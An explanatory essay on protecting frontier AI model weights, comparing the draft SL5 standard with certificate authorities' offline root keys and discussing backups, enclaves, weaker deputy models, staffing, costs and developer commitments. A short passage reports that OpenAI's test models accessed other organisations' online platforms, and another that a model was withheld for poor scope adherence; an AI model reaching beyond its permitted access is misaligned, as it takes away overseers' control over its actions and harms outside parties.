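| Unreleased checkpoints | The training run, testers | The same for checkpoints set aside; an isolated network for the rest | Slower testing and repair |
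| Internal models | Staff and AI agents, all day | An isolated network, two-person rules | Special buildings, vetted staff, little outgoing data |
| Public models | Customers, all day | Offline storage for backups and some keys only | The revenue, if the developer took the model offline |

### Backups and retired models

Backups fit the offline root key model best. Staff write the encrypted weights to drives, lock the drives away at two sites and keep the wrapping key in an HSM that is switched off. To restore the model, a quorum meets, activates the HSM and loads the weights onto an approved machine. Reading 1 TB from an ordinary hard disk at 250 MB a second takes a little over an hour, so most of the delay would come from getting the people together. A session as large as the DNS ceremony of May 2022, with 14 people for six hours, would use 84 hours of staff time, which is little for something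 that happens a few times a year.

An offline backup made during training is always somewhat out of date. Hardware faults often interrupt a large run, which then resumes from a recent checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), so the newest checkpoints have to stay online. If the developer sends one checkpoint a week to the safe and then loses everything else in a fire, it would have to repeat up to a week of training. On a cluster the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3, with 16,384 GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each, a full week would cost about $5.5 million. A developer can weigh that against the cost of more frequent trips to the safe.

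Retired models are nearly as easy to keep offline. Researchers may want to compare an old model with a new one or investigate something it once did, but they can usually wait. If the developer opened the safe once a quarter and ran all the requests in one session, a researcher would wait six or seven weeks on average. The developer could also destroy the model, as IANA plans to do with its old key signing key. This would protect the model better than any safe, but the developer couldn't undo it if the model turned out to be useful.

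A developer that takes a retired model's weights offline also has to find the other copies. Keeping one copy in a safe adds little protection if the same weights are still on a cloud server that someone forgot to clear.

### Unreleased checkpoints

Developers often hold back finished models. OpenAI did so in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later.

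A developer can move a model it has permanently retired into offline storage immediately. But it has to keep running a model to find out why it misbehaved or to train the next version from it, and testers have to run a model to check it for dangerous abilities before release. The developer can keep these copies on an isolated network, which slows testers somewhat and cuts them off from most of their usual online tools.

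OpenAI has accepted some of that disadvantage for another reason. Bloomberg reports that the company paused training of its most capable systems after its test models had accessed other organisations' online platforms, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. The measure restrains the models and is little evidence of how OpenAI protects the weights from thieves, but it suggests that a leading developer can carry on at least some of its training without letting the models reach the internet.

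### Models that only the developer uses

The draft SL5 standard describes an isolated network around the weight enclaves, called the "SL5 Network", which Thiergart and colleagues intend for training models and running them for the developer's own staff. It has no public services. In May 2025, Thiergart had listed whether inference could continue at SL5 as an open question. Under the draft, it can continue for internal users.

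This is weaker protection than a root key gets, because an intruder who gets into the enclave doesn't need to wait for a ceremony.

The developer loses less use of the model if the model has to send out less data. Mathematics is close to ideal, because a long calculation can end in a short proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased frontier model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the set contains 722 manuscripts and that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each manuscript is 100 KB of text, all 722 could leave an enclave in about a week at RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour.

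None of this shows that the weights were in an enclave. OpenAI's announcement doesn't discuss how the company stored them, and anyone can publish a proof produced by a model running on an ordinary server. "Unreleased" means only that customers can't use the model. Its weights could still be on many machines and accessible to many employees.

The release does show that a developer can publish results from a model without giving outsiders access to it. OpenAI did something similar when it announced on 26 October that an unreleased model had solved part of a famous problem about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Five outside physicists then checked the result. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they published about a million lines of computer-checkable proof, while the 1,147-page version in ordinary language remained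 unpublished.

### Weaker models as deputies

A certificate authority can keep its root key in a safe and use a subordinate key for its online work. An AI developer's closest equivalent to the subordinate key is a weaker model, which can substitute for the strongest one in two ways.

In the simpler arrangement, the developer offers the public a weaker model and keeps its strongest one for internal use. OpenAI was in roughly this position in autumn 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing its internal mathematics model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, which it was selling at the time. The arrangement may be temporary. OpenAI says it is working to release the internal model, although Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) described it as unreleased in late November.

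In the other arrangement, the strong model plans experiments inside the enclave and weaker models outside it run them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this as a way to reduce outgoing data. The weaker models are still on the isolated SL5 Network, so they are not exposed to the internet as an authority's online keys are.

About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked at once on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, according to ClawBeat. If that many agents in an enclave shared an outgoing limit of 400 KB an hour, each could send out 40 bytes an hour, or about seven words. They could still talk to one another inside the enclave, but they couldn't direct 10,000 separate experiments outside it step by step.

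The same project divided the work a little like the draft does. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the internal model's agents reached their result after about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to turn it into a formal proof and verify it. The weaker model could do this partly because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Most research plans can't be checked this way. If a deputy misunderstands an experiment, the result may just look like a failed idea, and the strong model would have to use some of its small data allowance to find out.

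The stronger model also makes mistakes, so its work needs checking too. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematics manuscripts a day after release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. At that stage, about 42 percent of the main results had a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

#### What a deputy limits and what it leaves out

A deputy limits the loss. Someone who steals it gets its abilities and not those of the model in the enclave. How much this helps depends on how far apart the two models are. Let *S* be the harm from a theft of the strongest model and *D* the harm from a theft of the deputy, with chances *p*ₛ and *p*_d of each happening. The expected harm is about

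*p*ₛ*S* + *p*_d*D*.

Suppose a public model has a 10 percent chance of theft and an isolated one has 1 percent, and set *S* at 100. Serving the strongest model to the public gives an expected harm of 10. Isolating it gives the following:

| Harm if someone steals the deputy | Expected harm in total |
|---|---|
| 90 | 10 |
| 60 | 7 |
| 20 | 3 |

The probabilities are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A deputy nearly as good as the original adds almost no security, while a much weaker one adds a lot but gives customers a much worse product. Competition pushes developers towards the top row. In September 2026, OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. The case for a deputy is stronger if stolen models below some capability threshold can't do serious damage, because the developer can then aim for the best model under that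 threshold.

The developer can also replace the deputy by training another model and switching customers to it, but training can take months, while an authority can generate a new subordinate key in seconds. The thief's copy would still work after the switch because the developer can't revoke it. Subordinate keys are safe to expose because the authority can revoke them.

A subordinate key contains no information about the root key, but a developer may well train the deputy model on the strong model's answers, since distillation is a good way to improve a small model. Each improvement made this way copies some of the strong model's ability into a less protected file.

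### Will internal research matter more than customers?

A lab can more easily keep its best model internal if selling it isn't the main source of the model's value. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to be the case for a lab that is close to automating its own research.

The financial evidence from 2026 mostly points the other way for now. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives figures from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public:

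- Revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second.
- Over nine months it was $33.24 billion, about 13 times as much as in the same period of 2025.
- More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with just over 950 a year earlier.
- Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

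The third-quarter figure comes to about $184 million a day. Not all of that depends on the best model, but a developer that withdrew it could lose the customers who want it to rivals. Anthropic's spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it needs much more income. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had also returned to an operating loss. That loss makes it even harder to hold back a model the company could sell.

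OpenAI also kept releasing strong models. It began rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide the day after it published the mathematics manuscripts. Some weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it called its most capable model for complex professional work.

Some evidence supports the draft's view. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September, so its models are clearly valuable to it as workers. But a company can use a model internally and sell it too, and the figure doesn't show whether the two uses have begun to compete. Accounts don't show this either, because they record revenue and not the value of internal research.

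The draft's claim is a forecast about labs more advanced than any in 2026, so these figures don't refute it. But they make it unlikely that developers will stop selling their top models soon. More plausibly, developers will delay each release by some months and use the newest model only inside the company. An enclave would protect the model during that delay, when a stolen copy may be worth most to a competitor. After release, the developer would need the protections for public models discussed earlier.

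### Buildings, staff and couriers

A certificate authority can protect its root key with a safe and a small room, but an SL5 developer needs secure rooms for its data centres and for every office from which staff use the network. Thiergart and colleagues base these rooms on American rules for handling intelligence secrets. The rooms have no wireless devices, no video calls, and no windows except where safety codes require them. Their walls block radio signals and muffle speech.

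The draft includes offices because engineers won't all move to the data centre. Thiergart said in 2025 that getting them "to move to the desert" would be extremely hard. Staff can work from a secure room in a city such as San Francisco, over a link encrypted by at least two devices in series. The devices come from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the traffic. But the task force isn't sure that any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

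The secure rooms require a lot of staff time. Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter unescorted, and there must always be two of them. Staffing a room day and night takes 17,520 hours of their time a year, or about ten full-time employees. Everyone else, including a technician replacing a GPU, needs an escort. Employees with this clearance go through interviews and a detailed background check, repeat the screening every 13 months, and accept restrictions on their work after they leave.

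Private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough. Thiergart considers government clearance too slow for the industry, and it is also a problem for the many technical staff at American labs who are not US citizens.

Researchers would also have to wait to bring in new datasets. The draft requires staff to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it for attacks on AI models, such as poisoned training examples. The task force concedes that no known screening reliably stops a sophisticated attacker.

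#### Training across several sites

Each weight enclave must sit within a single facility and have no direct network connection to the others, so large transfers between them go on encrypted drives. This works well for a finished model, because a courier only has to deliver it to each site once.

Training is much harder to split up this way because the sites have to keep exchanging updates. A courier carrying 1 TB once a day moves an average of 12 MB a second, which many home internet connections can match, so the volume is manageable, but the wait between deliveries is a problem. If a training step takes ten seconds, sites that normally exchange updates at every step would have to do so once every 8,640 steps.

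Between exchanges, each site's copy of the weights would drift away from the others. The draft's speculative example of a daily exchange is for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The task force asks for better ideas and accepts that training across sites may be infeasible. A developer could instead train at a single site, but that site would need enough land, electricity and chips for the whole run.

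In a proposal for a government programme, published by the think tank IFP, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for a security project, but little compared with the $895 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to spend. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The proposal starts with inference-only pilot sites, which avoid the problem of splitting a training run.

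### Ready by 2028 or 2029, active within six months

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to work this way now. Developers would have to do the slow work in advance, which includes building the rooms, vetting the staff, and persuading chip makers to add security features. They would then use the six months to move weights and people into the finished facilities.

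This approach spares developers years of lost productivity if the danger never arrives, but it depends on noticing the danger in time. The draft notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might build its own successor within one or two years. If those forecasts are right, the models that most need SL5 could arrive before the facilities are ready. The forecasts may well be wrong, as company forecasts often are, but the task force relies on them to explain its urgency.

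Switching late has another drawback that certificate authorities avoid. An authority that opens a new high-security site can generate a root key there that has never existed anywhere else. A developer that activates SL5 would usually bring in weights it had already trained under weaker protection. If a spy copied them before the move, the enclave protects a model that the spy already has. To get the full benefit, the developer would have to train a new model, or at least a substantial improvement, inside the enclave.

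### What developers have promised

Published commitments fall well short of SL5. According to Nevo's 2025 proposal, Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. RAND's SL2 measures are meant to stop opportunistic professionals and require no offline copies. Nevo found no commitment from OpenAI to any specific security measure, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic went further in May 2025 with the two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data described earlier, but it designed them to stop sophisticated attackers other than states. Companies revise these policies often, so the wording may have changed since.

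Actual security may be better or worse than the promises. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few working on parts of SL4 and some far behind. She stressed that this was her informal estimate.

IFP gives two reasons why companies might not fully secure their models even if they take the threat seriously. A company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model, and if it alone pays for strong security, its competitors can move faster. Both reasons apply most strongly to internal models, where isolation slows daily research. They apply much less to backups and retired models, which a developer could put in a safe this year without its researchers or customers noticing much.
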